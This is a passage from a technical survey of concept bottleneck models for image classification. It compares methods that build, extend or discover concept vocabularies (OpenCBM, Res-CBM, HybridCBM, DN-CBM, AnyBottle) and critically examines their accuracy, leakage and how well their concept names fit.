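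| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Label-free CBM predicted bird species almost as well as the CBM with human labels, although its concept scores were far worse. This is likely because its backbone, like that of every other bird classifier except LaBo, had already been trained to tell the 200 species apart, so species information could pass through the concept units regardless of their names. LaBo, which had no such backbone, did badly.

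The concept AUCs of around 0.3 are odd because random guessing gives 0.5. Values that low would mean that the models rank images backwards, which is hard to believe of several models at once. The numbers would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, where the score for guessing equals the share of positive labels. On Shapes3d that share is about 0.12, since 5 of the 42 concepts apply to each image. Either way, the concepts learned from human labels are much better, but the distance from chance is uncertain.

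To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They train one linear classifier on the true labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. The gap is the second classifier's F1 minus the first's. They repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k and compute

leakage = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(gap, 0)

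where Z is 1 minus the average F1 from the true labels, so that the maximum is 1. Scores that predict the class better than the true labels do must be leaking.

On CelebA, leakage was 0.41 for the CBM with human labels, 0.42 for LaBo, 0.53 for Label-free CBM, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 for the LLaVA baseline. On birds, the CBM with human labels had the highest leakage, at 0.10, and the others had at most 0.02. However, Marcou and colleagues found that the true bird attributes together identify the species perfectly. Inaccurate machine scores therefore have little chance of doing better, so their low leakage values are weak evidence that the concepts are free of leakage.

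Debole and colleagues also tested whether each learned concept carried information about one true concept or several. On a scale where 1 means complete separation, the CBM with human labels scored 0.99 on Shapes3d, 0.74 on CelebA and 0.75 on birds. The best scores among the other models were 0.28, 0.39 and 0.60. The CBM with human labels also did better on every dataset on their last measure, which penalises a model when its concepts are correlated in ways the true labels aren't.

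They conclude that such models are not yet an accurate substitute for expert annotation. This is convincing for the fairly small models they tested. They expected larger models, though more costly, to do better, and Shi and colleagues have since found some support for this. Shi and colleagues paired phrases such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" with alternatives that changed only the action or state. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, preferred the correct phrase in 82.6% of 236 pairs. OWLv2, the object detector that supplies their training labels, did so in 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o had also helped to write the phrases, so the comparison may overstate its advantage.

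Another approach is to allow for the errors in machine-made labels during training. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes measuring how uncertain each label is and using that in training. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) proposes refining such models with a small number of annotations.

### A different list on every run

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompts can produce different vocabularies. Shi and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100 by running the whole pipeline five times, using Label-free CBM's three prompts with a newer model, GPT-3.5. In each run, they made six requests per class and kept an average of 17.49 concepts per class after filtering.

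They then compared all ten pairs of vocabularies. Two concepts matched if the cosine similarity of their text embeddings was above 0.75, and each concept could match only one other. The overlap, defined as the number of matched pairs divided by the total number of matched pairs and unmatched concepts, averaged 0.48. For two lists of equal length, that means about 65% of the concepts on each list have a counterpart on the other, even though concepts can match when they are worded differently.

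Some of the remaining differences between lists may be harmless, for example if one run produces "wings" and another produces a description of their colour and shape. But a new list can also change the model's explanations, even when accuracy stays almost the same. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet list, accuracy went from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the concepts behind individual decisions, and their weights, could be quite different. A specialist's approval of one list therefore doesn't extend to the next one the pipeline produces. The obvious precaution is to save the list and treat it as part of the model.

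### Concepts from images and reference texts

V2C-CBM, by He and colleagues, doesn't use a language model. It starts from common English words and combines them into phrases such as "white fur". It also uses 200,000 ImageNet photographs without their labels. For each class, it uses CLIP to find the photographs that best match the class name, and keeps the 500 words and phrases that most often fit those photographs. It then matches the class's own training images to their nearest concepts and puts the most frequent ones on the list.

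Trained on all the data, V2C-CBM averaged 85.6% accuracy across its test datasets, compared with 85.2% for LaBo. With one image per class, it averaged 57.8%, compared with 63.0% for LaBo. He et al. note that a few photographs may not show every important feature. If a bird's head is hidden, "black head" may be left off the concept list, whereas a language model can supply it from general knowledge.

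The phrases are shorter and mostly describe visible features. For the brambling, a small finch, the top three are "black head", "brown back" and "common bird". But some phrases describe the setting of the photograph, such as "white enclosure", which is among the top concepts for the polar bear. In another test, He and colleagues removed all food-related words from the vocabulary and trained the model to recognise dishes. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 86.3%, so the classifier still worked well using words unrelated to food.

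Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, still use a language model, but supply it with descriptions of each class from online reference works and specialist websites. They instruct GPT-3.5 to describe the class's appearance from this text. To test the resulting lists, they used CLIP to pick the highest-scoring concepts for each image and GPT-4o to judge whether those concepts were relevant to it. On skin diseases, the share of relevant concepts rose from 10.18% without the reference texts to 40.76% with them. On birds it rose only from 31.73% to 36.10%, perhaps because GPT-3.5 could already produce most of the relevant information about birds without the websites. Because another language model judged relevance, the size of these gains is less certain than their direction.

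Training made a larger difference on birds, where the relevance of Zhong and colleagues' full model reached 72.49%. The model learns a separate attention pattern over the image for each concept, and its training objective raises the scores of the concepts listed for the image's class. On CIFAR-10, removing this objective cut relevance from 89.64% to 9.88% and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. However, the objective also rewards listed concepts that are not visible in a particular photograph, so a high score may partly reflect which features the species usually has.

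All of these methods still produce a fixed vocabulary. Oikarinen and colleagues found that their ImageNet model misclassified a barn spider as a European garden spider because no concept on the list separated the two. They did not correct such errors, since adding a concept would have required retraining both the concept layer and the final layer. Adding a concept to Zhong and colleagues' model would require training a new attention pattern and new class weights, while LaBo and V2C-CBM would need only new class weights.

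## Adding concepts after training

Oikarinen and colleagues knew why their model confused the two spiders, but adding a concept to separate them would have required retraining. Tan and colleagues want users to be able to try such a concept immediately. A birdwatcher may want to know whether a bird's belly affects the classification when the model's concept list covers only wings and heads. A developer may suspect that the model recognises gulls by the sky behind them, but a list of bird parts has no entry for "sky". Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* that researchers keep discovering new biomarkers, which can make a fixed list of medical concepts out of date.

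### How OpenCBM rewrites a trained classifier

Tan and colleagues' model, OpenCBM, uses CLIP, which can turn any phrase into a vector. If an image network produces features in the same vector space, a user can rewrite its final layer in terms of phrases chosen after training.

Training therefore has to teach the network to classify well while keeping its features close to where CLIP would place them. For each class c, Tan and colleagues run the training images through CLIP's image encoder and average the results, which gives a class average P_c. If g(x) stands for the trainable network's features for image x, the loss is

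loss = classification error − β × cos(g(x), P_c)

The last term rewards features that point towards the average of the image's own class. Tan and colleagues use averages because CLIP sometimes places a photograph among those of another species, and aligning each image separately would copy that mistake. On the CUB birds, with β = 1, aligning with averages gave 81.8% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for aligning each image separately. Raising β to 5 increased the accuracy with averages to 83.3%.

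After training, each class has a vector v_c in the final layer, and its score is g(x) · v_c. The user supplies k phrases, and CLIP's text encoder turns them into vectors t₁ to t_k. Least squares then finds the weights α that bring their weighted sum as close as possible to v_c. Whatever is left over is the residual R_c:

v_c = α₁t₁ + … + α_k t_k + R_c

Multiplying both sides by the image features gives the class score:

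g(x) · v_c = α₁ g(x) · t₁ + … + α_k g(x) · t_k + g(x) · R_c

Each g(x) · t_i is a concept activation and each α_i is the class's weight for that concept, so the final layer is now a CBM plus one unnamed term. The user can add, remove or replace concepts by solving the same small least-squares problem with a different concept list, which requires no images or retraining.

The effect of editing the concept list depends on whether the user keeps the residual, the term not covered by the named concepts. If the user keeps it, the right-hand side always adds up to g(x) · v_c, so no choice of list can change a prediction. Using a list of car parts would change the bird classifier's explanations but not its accuracy. If the user drops the residual, the named concepts alone determine the prediction, and accuracy depends on how well they cover v_c. When Tan and colleagues increased the number of phrases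 per class from three to five, accuracy on one species, the yellow-breasted chat, rose from 50% to 94.4%. However, the highest-scoring phrase for the photograph they show was "yellow-breasted chat has a yellow body with black streaks", which includes the species name.

OpenCBM reaches 83.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 79.9% for a plain ResNet-18 (the same kind of network without the alignment), 75.5% for a linear probe on CLIP, and 74.3% for Label-free CBM, the best earlier CBM in the comparison. The 83.3% is for the full classifier, including the residual, although a long enough list of concepts comes close without it. The gain over the plain network must therefore come from training with CLIP's class averages, and the open vocabulary doesn't affect it.

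### Why a good fit proves little

Suppose features have only two dimensions and the class vector for "cardinal" is v = (3, 4). A user asks about "red bill", which CLIP places at (1, 0). The best weight is 3, and the residual is (0, 4). The user then tries "accordion", which CLIP places at (0.6, 0.8). The best weight is 5, and since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), there is no residual. Judged by the residual, "accordion" explains the class completely and "red bill" explains only part of it.

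If the user enters both, least squares gives "accordion" a weight of 5 and "red bill" a weight of 0. The weight of "red bill", and so its importance, was 3 before, although the network has not changed.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a single word's vector will rarely line up with a class vector. But weighted sums of word vectors can match every class vector exactly if there are as many independent word vectors as dimensions, even if the words have nothing to do with birds. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the network uses those concepts.

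Tan and colleagues acknowledge that countless combinations of vectors would reproduce the same classifier, most of them meaningless to people. They argue that the purpose of interpretable machine learning is to find a combination people can understand. This is a fair defence of OpenCBM as a way to summarise a classifier, but it is less convincing for a user who wants to know what the classifier relies on.

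The same difficulty affects the search for missing concepts. When the user's phrases leave a large residual, OpenCBM can search a long list for other phrases that match it. It picks the phrase whose vector has the largest absolute cosine with the residual, then subtracts the multiple of that vector that shrinks the residual most. It removes the phrase from the list and repeats until the squared length of the residual falls below a threshold. In the example, the search would start from (0, 4) and could pick "accordion" with a weight of 3.2, which leaves (−1.92, 1.44) and cuts the squared length from 16 to 5.76.

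The search never checks whether a photograph could show the property. Tan and colleagues ran it on the class vector of the yellow-breasted chat, starting from Label-free CBM's concepts. They searched two lists, LaBo's and a set of 2,000 phrases they had collected from a language model. The first phrases found included "tree" and "melodious song". Tan and colleagues suggest that such finds could give experts new ideas. "Tree" might well, since it could mean that the classifier uses the background. "Melodious song" is more like the "loud, rasping voice" on Label-free CBM's list, a phrase that CLIP probably just associates with certain birds.

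### Deleting a concept from the classifier

OpenCBM also offers a more direct test, which changes the classifier itself. To delete a phrase with vector t, it finds the multiple γt closest to each class vector and subtracts it:

new v_c = v_c − γ_c t

Deleting "red bill" changes (3, 4) to (0, 4). This requires no concept list, so a developer can delete "sky" from a bird classifier and see which species it then classifies less accurately.

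Tan and colleagues tried the procedure with the 200 species names. Deleting a class's own name lowered its accuracy for 173.6 of the 200 classes, averaged over three trained models. They take this as evidence that the network's features align with CLIP's text vectors, which is reasonable for species names. But CUB has only about 29 test photographs per species, so a single changed prediction can lower a class's accuracy. Deleting "Sooty Albatross" also changed the accuracy of other species. Deleting unrelated words would show how many classes lose accuracy even when their own name is kept.

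Species names are also the phrases most likely to pass the test, because training aligned the network with one average per species. The test is less informative about phrases such as "yellow belly". Deletion also has the accordion problem. For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the class vector (3, 4) reduces it to (0, 0). A drop in accuracy shows that the classifier depends on the direction, but not that the word is a good name for it.

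### Replacing the whole list

Du and colleagues object that OpenCBM can add and remove concepts but cannot replace the entire list. However, Tan and colleagues describe full replacement, which is mathematically possible because each new list gets a new fit. Du and colleagues instead train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes a concept's text vector and returns the concept's weight for every class, so it can produce weights for phrases it never saw in training.

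They trained it on concepts from GPT-3, then replaced these with complete new lists that two newer language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, wrote in response to the same kinds of prompts. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly with a large version of CLIP and no further training.

| Concept list | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
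| GPT-3 (used in training) | 97.2 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 51.4 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.9 | 62.3 | 23.1 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 59.7 | 28.7 | 35.7 | 50.6 |

The swap does little harm to a classifier with ten everyday classes but ruins one with 200 bird species. Du and colleagues report that the model can adapt with one more pass through the training images, and they advise caution with specialised categories. The hypernetwork's task is harder than OpenCBM's least squares because it must predict a concept's weight from its wording alone.

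*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) also computes the weights from text, but without CLIP. It trains a small network to map the features of a frozen, already trained classifier into the embedding space of an ordinary sentence encoder, using the classifier's own probabilities as the target. If the classifier gives an image a 90% probability of being a goldfish, the mapped features should lie close to the embedding of "an image of a goldfish". Any phrase can then serve as a concept. Its activation is the cosine similarity between the phrase's embedding and the image's mapped features, and its weight for a class is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the phrase and the class name.

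On ImageNet, with 20,000 common English words as concepts, a ResNet-50 converted in this way reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original. The best converted classifier reached 86.4%, compared with 87.5% before conversion. Sammani and colleagues had first removed class names, their synonyms and their broader categories from the word list.

These losses are small for a vocabulary that the user can change at will. The explanations, though, depend heavily on what the sentence encoder associates with each class name. For a photograph of a dumbbell, the top concept was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues link this to a known bias in the training data, where most photographs of dumbbells include an arm. But a sentence encoder would probably place that phrase near "dumbbell" whatever the training photographs showed.

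### Learning what the list misses, then naming it

OpenCBM looks for concept names after the classifier is complete. Res-CBM, by Shang and colleagues, instead uses the training images to find what its concept list lacks. It starts with a base list of general concepts and ConceptNet entries related to the classes. It also has a longer list of candidate concepts, which are nouns and adjectives taken from structured descriptions of photographs.

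In the first stage, Res-CBM adds a few unnamed vectors to the base list, each of which produces a score for every image as a concept does. For each batch of images, it first trains only the weights of the named concepts, then freezes them and trains the unnamed vectors and their weights to correct the remaining errors. This resembles the side channel of the hybrid post-hoc CBM, except that the extra information passes through about ten numbers instead of a layer that takes all the features as input.

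The second stage turns the unnamed vectors into concepts one at a time. Res-CBM discards one of them and puts in a new vector, which starts near the average of the named concepts. This vector learns to improve the classification while a penalty pulls it towards the candidate list:

penalty = 1 − (mean cosine with the five nearest candidates)

The process continues until no unnamed vectors remain. If the penalty is too weak, the vectors end up far from every candidate word, and if it is too strong, they move to whatever word is nearby and contribute little to the classification. Because the penalty averages over five candidates, a vector can also end up between several words, so that no single name describes it exactly.

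On CIFAR-10, Res-CBM added ten concepts to a base list of 237 and reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for a linear probe. On CIFAR-100, it added 15 concepts to a list of 372 and reached 67.9%, compared with 70.0% for the probe.

Shang and colleagues also used six datasets with human concept labels, which allowed a comparison with an ordinary CBM. Five are parts of LAD, a collection of labelled photographs. All the models use the same frozen version of CLIP, and the figures are percentages of correct predictions.

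| Dataset | Linear probe | CBM with human labels | Res-CBM, base list only | Res-CBM, with added concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 94.3 | 89.6 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| Electronics | 86.6 | 78.3 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Fruit | 73.9 | 55.4 | 43.6 | 66.2 |
| Hairstyles | 49.2 | 33.9 | 14.3 | 38.6 |
| Vehicles | 86.7 | 79.1 | 75.5 | 83.0 |
| CUB birds | 72.1 | 65.1 | 59.9 | 62.4 |
| Reported mean | 77.1 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 70.1 |

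The added concepts close more than half of the gap to the linear probe, and with them Res-CBM outperforms the model trained on human labels on five of the six datasets. The exception is the bird dataset, where the gain is only about 2.5 points. Shang and colleagues suspect that common words can't express the small differences between similar species, and they propose a specialised candidate list for such tasks. Someone would have to write that list, and the method was meant to reduce this kind of work.

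Shang and colleagues give two examples of discovered concepts. "Rough" helps the model tell hawthorns from peaches, which seems right because hawthorns have the rougher surface. "Nectar" helps it tell honeybees from dragonflies. Their explanation is that honeybees gather nectar from flowers, but nectar is hardly ever visible in a photograph. The vector may well respond to the flowers instead, in which case a dragonfly resting on a blossom would get a high score for "nectar".

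### Translating a vector into words

Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025) point out in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* that a finite candidate list also limits what Res-CBM can discover. Their HybridCBM combines a fixed set of GPT-3.5 phrases with a second set of learned vectors. To name these vectors, they trained a concept translator, a GPT-2-type language model that reverses CLIP's text encoder by turning a vector into a phrase. They trained it on about 1.7 million phrases and 570,000 image–text pairs, and it can produce phrases that are not on any list.

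HybridCBM reached 68.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than Res-CBM. Averaged over 11 datasets with all the training images, it nearly matched the linear probe (86.83% against 86.84%). With one image per class, it outperformed the probe (58.6% against 52.3%).

Liu and colleagues also measured whether the names fit. For a photograph of each bird species, they asked GPT-4o whether each of the top five concepts had any relationship with the image. When they trained the vectors only to reduce the classification error, GPT-4o accepted 0.05% of the names. They then added training terms that pull the vectors towards the class names and images, keep them distinct from one another and make them resemble the GPT-3.5 phrases as a group. With these terms, GPT-4o accepted 46.2% of the names, close to the 48.5% it accepted for the GPT-3.5 phrases. The classifier's accuracy fell from 84.60% to 84.54%.

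A classifier can be just as accurate when almost all of its learned concepts have irrelevant names as when the names fit about half the time. The names matter more when training images are scarce. When He and colleagues removed the food words from their dish classifier's vocabulary, accuracy fell by 28.9 points with one image per dish, over four times the drop with the full training set.

Even the better names can include traits that aren't visible, as GPT-3's lists do. For the palm warbler, the translator produced "yellowish throat", which a birdwatcher can check, but also "high-pitched in the trees" and "lays 3-5 eggs". The translator can write a fluent phrase for any vector, whether or not the phrase captures what matters for the classification. A stricter test of a name would be to encode it with CLIP, replace the learned vector with the result and see whether the classifier still works.

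### Learning a late concept from discarded images

Res-CBM and HybridCBM learn new concepts from the full set of training images, which is impossible once those images are gone. A hospital may have to delete its images, or a model may be trained on classes in batches, where the images from each batch are discarded before the next arrives. For example, if "webbed feet" is added to the vocabulary with a batch that contains geese, duck photographs from an earlier batch can no longer be used to learn the concept.

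Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, found a way round this. For each image i, let z_i be the features of the image network, and let u_i be the vector from a model of the CLIP type. If a phrase has the text vector e, its score for that image is u_i · e. To learn to predict this score from the features, least squares needs the sum of z_i (u_i · e) over all images. But

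Σ z_i (u_i · e) = (Σ z_i u_iᵀ) e

The matrix in brackets doesn't involve the phrase, so the model can compute it while the images are still available, store it, and multiply it by e when someone thinks of the concept, even years later. The only other thing the model needs is a matrix of products among the features, which doesn't involve the phrase either. The result is the same concept predictor that training on every past image would give, and in Ji and colleagues' experiments the two predictors agreed to within rounding error.

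Similar stored sums let the model recompute the class weights, so a concept added later can change how it recognises older classes. Letting older classes use these later concepts raised their accuracy by 7.4 points on birds and 6.6 points on types of aircraft. In OpenCBM, a new concept changes only the explanation, not the classifier's predictions, when the residual is kept.

A concept added after training can also push the model towards the wrong class. Ji and colleagues track "yellow crown", which was added with the fourth batch of bird species. For a photograph of a prothonotary warbler, which has a yellow crown, the concept scored 2.97 and moved the model 1.82 points towards the correct species over the hooded warbler. For a photograph of a hooded warbler, it scored 3.13 and moved the model 1.92 points towards the wrong species. The explanation does at least let a user see which concept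 to distrust.

### What an open vocabulary still depends on

A user can type any phrase, but someone has to think of the phrase or supply a list to search. Cagliyan and colleagues object that such a list comes from outside the dataset, so it can miss cues specific to its images and favour phrases that restate the class name. HybridCBM's translator removes the need for a list, but it can only describe what CLIP's embedding space represents.

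The image model also has to associate the phrase with what the user means by it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to shrink as models like CLIP improve. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) provides a check that species names can't. It maps the features of existing classifiers into CLIP's space and compares the resulting scores with human labels for 28 attributes of everyday objects. The AUC was 0.8 (guessing gives 0.5), which is useful but well below the roughly 98% that models trained on human labels reach on the bird attributes.

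Both of those figures mix differences between classes with differences within a class. For colour concepts added late to the vocabulary, Ji and colleagues isolated the differences within a class by testing how well the scores distinguished birds of the same species. The AUC was 49.0% when the concepts were learned only from the newest images and 53.2% with the stored sums, so even the better version was barely better than guessing. OpenCBM may have the same weakness, since its training pulls all the birds of a species towards a single average. A user who asks about the oil on one tern's feathers will get a score that probably reflects terns in general more than that bird.

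## Concepts discovered in the network or written for each image

Most open vocabularies still depend on phrases that someone supplies, but two groups of methods start without a list. The first looks for patterns in the features of a trained network and then names them. The second has a model describe each image in ordinary sentences and predicts the class from those sentences.

### Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

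Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, start from the distinctions already present in CLIP's features. Their model, DN-CBM, finds them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites features as a few active units from a large dictionary. For an image with features a, the encoder gives each unit an activation u, which is zero or positive, and the decoder uses the activations to rebuild the features:

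a ≈ u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + u_h p_h

Each unit has its own vector p, and there are many more units than features. The version for one common CLIP model has 4,096 units for 512 features. Training minimises

loss = ‖rebuilt features − a‖² + λ (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_h)

The last term pushes most activations to zero, so the SAE represents each image with only a few units. Training needs images but no labels. Rao and colleagues used CC3M, which contains about three million images from the web.

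The vectors p lie in CLIP's space, so they can be compared with text. Rao and colleagues encode 20,000 common English words and label each unit with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with its p. For a photograph of a ball pit, the most active units include "colorful", "spheres" and "fence". A sparse linear layer then learns the classes from the activations. Only this layer changes between datasets. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. All results use the same CLIP model.

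| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| DN-CBM | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| LaBo | 78.9 | – | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| Label-free CBM | 75.4 | 50.6 | 94.6 | 77.4 |

A single set of units nearly matches the linear probe on all four datasets and beats the concept lists that a language model wrote separately for each dataset. None of the four is as specialised as CUB, and Rao and colleagues suggest a much larger dictionary for fine distinctions.

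High accuracy doesn't mean the names fit, so Rao and colleagues also showed people the images that most activated each unit. The closer a unit's vector was to its word, the more often people saw a common theme in the images. Many of the units furthest from their words had no clear theme. The procedure still names these units, because it gives every unit the nearest word, however far away that word is.

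A unit's name also depends on the word list. Two units were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the list, each unit got the right one. When they instead removed "bridge", the arch bridge unit was named "prague" and the suspension bridge unit "lisbon", each a city with a famous bridge of that kind. A user who read "prague" in an explanation would be unlikely to guess that the unit responds to arches.

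Some names are at least accurate enough to use for improving a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained DN-CBM on photographs in which every land bird was on land and every waterbird on water, then tested it on photographs without this pattern. Keeping only the concepts that described birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing the bird concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. This required names that distinguish birds from scenery, which is much easier than distinguishing two kinds of bridge.

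Some SAEs have more than 100,000 units. The usual way to name so many, as *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes, is to give a language model the images or texts that activate a unit and ask what they have in common. *Concepts from Representations* names units this way, then has a language model score the phrases and discards those that describe the background, are not visible, or do not separate the classes. This should remove phrases like "melodious song". But a developer who wants to know whether the encoder responds to the sky behind gulls will not find "sky" among the remaining concepts.

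### A different set of concepts for each image

DN-CBM's naming step needs CLIP. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, convert any image classifier and can do without names. They collect the network's features for many images in a matrix A and approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

A ≈ U C

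Each row of C is a concept vector, and U gives the amount of each concept in each row of A. Since no entry is negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. A new image's score for a concept is the cosine similarity between its features and the concept vector.

These cosines are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every concept affects the score of some class, even if the concept is absent from the image. A sparse final layer limits the number of concepts each class uses, but with many classes, nearly every concept can still affect at least one. In Label-free CBM's ImageNet model, an average of 4,238 of the 4,521 concepts affected at least one class score for a given image.

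Schrodi and colleagues therefore subtract a learned offset from each concept's score, keep the k highest results and set the rest to zero. On ImageNet they kept 42 of 3,000 concepts per image and reached 79.32% accuracy. The original network reached 80.9%, and Label-free CBM built on the same network reached 78.09%. On birds they needed a larger share, 64 of 200 concepts, and reached 74.96%, compared with 76.7% for the original network.

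Keeping few concepts also limits leakage. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by replacing their concept vectors with random ones. The random vectors still classified well when many were active, but their accuracy fell quickly as the number of active concepts shrank, while the discovered concepts lost much less. High accuracy with few active concepts is therefore some evidence that the concepts capture something specific, though not that a person would understand them.

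The model presents a concept as a set of image crops, with a number instead of a name. Concept 1985, for example, appears as crops of saw blades. When Schrodi and colleagues edited the blade out of a picture of a chainsaw, the concept's score fell by about half. In their user study, people strongly preferred the model's explanations to Label-free CBM's, perhaps partly because the model's concepts are usually visible. For one photograph of a car, its explanation showed crops of dark windows and bodywork, while Label-free CBM's included "chauffeur" and "wedding".

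Showing a concept as image crops avoids giving it a bad name, but viewers must work out which shared property defines it, and sometimes there isn't one. Schrodi and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen ImageNet concepts and found that 12 mixed several unrelated patterns. They also tried naming concepts with GPT-4o. It did well overall, but many names were poor, especially for abstract concepts, so they corrected names or wrote them by hand where needed.

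### How AnyBottle builds a short list

Checking names by hand is practical for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands, so *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects a small part of the dictionary before naming anything.

The method starts with a fixed CLIP-type image network, which divides each picture into patches, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 8,192 units trained on the patches. A unit's score for an image is its highest activation on any patch. The method also trains a small ordinary classifier, called the teacher, on the same network's features. The teacher has no concepts, and the selected concepts should reproduce its outputs. Before selecting concepts, the method adjusts the SAE to the task so that the teacher gives similar outputs when the SAE's rebuilt features replace the originals.

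The concepts are then added one at a time. In each round, least squares predicts the teacher's outputs Y from the concepts selected so far, whose scores form the matrix C_S:

R = Y − C_S W

Here W holds the fitted weights, including a constant for each class, and R is the part of the teacher's output that the current concepts do not explain. The procedure takes the 200 images with the largest errors and looks for patches that matter to the teacher's prediction but not to the current concept model's. Units that are active on those patches become the candidates. If c is the column of a candidate's scores over all images, then the candidate gets the rating

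rating = ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖

and the one with the highest rating joins the list.

Suppose there are four photographs and one class, "golf ball". With the current concepts, the class score is too low by 2 and 1 on the first two photographs and too high by 1 and 2 on the last two, so R = (2, 1, −1, −2). The unit for "small spheres" is active on the first two, with scores (1, 1, 0, 0), so its rating is 3 / √2 ≈ 2.1. The unit for "grass" is active on the first three, with scores (1, 1, 1, 0), so its rating is 2 / √3 ≈ 1.2. "Small spheres" is chosen because it is active only where the class score should go up. Stammer and colleagues report a similar case from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Round 11 added a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and round 15 added small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

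Selection ends when the concept model is about as accurate as the teacher or when further rounds stop helping. Stammer and colleagues then train the final classifier to work with only the first l concepts in the ordered list, for any l. At each training step, they draw l at random and set every later concept to zero, a technique called nested dropout. The classifier can then go down the list and stop once it is confident enough. Two concepts gave 90% confidence for a photograph of a gorilla, while a harder photograph of a polar bear took five concepts to pass 50% and fourteen to reach 95%.

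The table shows the average number of concepts selected over three runs and the difference in accuracy from the teacher, in percentage points. Accuracy is balanced, so each class counts equally regardless of how many images it has.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts selected | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
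| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

On every dataset except skin lesions, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier trained on the full dictionary of 8,192 units. The linear classifier's count includes only units that were active on at least five test images, but it includes them regardless of their weight, so it may include many that hardly affected a prediction.

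Much of the reduction also seems to depend little on careful selection. Stammer and colleagues tried picking units at random instead of by rating. Averaged over the five datasets without skin lesions, the random lists had 192 concepts and the selected lists 85, and both came within 0.2 points of the teacher's accuracy. Selecting by rating therefore roughly halves a list that is already short. It also gives better concepts, since the patches that activate a selected unit resemble one another more than those that activate a random unit.

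### Missing units and wrong names

Skin lesions were a difficult case for AnyBottle. It selected 447 concepts, about half of the units active on the test images, for only seven classes. It needed the first 135 to reach 90% of its final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher.

The dictionary also contributed, because the SAE had first learned from ordinary web pictures. Without the adjustment to the task, AnyBottle fell 12.4 points short of the teacher on skin lesions instead of 2.2. No method that selects from a dictionary can find a concept the dictionary lacks. A fixed list has the same weakness, but an expert can read it and notice that, say, the "blue whitish veil" is missing. When the dictionary's units are unnamed, a missing concept shows up only as lost accuracy, and nobody can tell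 from that which concept is missing. In medicine, this is a good reason to keep experts involved even when they no longer write the list.

AnyBottle also copies the teacher's reliance on misleading cues. If the teacher recognises gulls by the sky, a unit for "sky" explains its output well and is likely to be selected. But a reviewer could find and remove that concept, since it would be one of only a few dozen.

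The short list makes it practical to name each unit more carefully. Stammer and colleagues use an automated agent, a vision-language model that can run experiments on a unit. It looks at the images that most activate the unit, proposes a name, and then generates or edits images to test it. If the guess is "red bill", for example, the agent could recolour the bill and see whether the activation drops. This gives much stronger support for a name than picking the nearest word.

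The agent still makes naming mistakes. It named one Imagenette unit after a petrol-pump nozzle and a car's fuel inlet, but several of the images that activate the unit probably show a chainsaw handle. The images did fairly consistently show a gripped mechanical part. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name, though they did not require this in their own experiments.

### Explanations written for each image

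A dictionary of units describes every image in the same terms, but a written description can mention anything, including details a fixed list has no term for, such as oil on one tern's feathers. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024) built a classifier on this idea in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*. A captioner, a model that writes text about images, produces a sentence about the photograph, and a second network predicts the class from that sentence.

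Ordinary captions leave out much of what a classifier needs, so Yamaguchi and Nishida train the captioner together with the classifier:

loss = classification error + λ × (distance from the original captioner's text)

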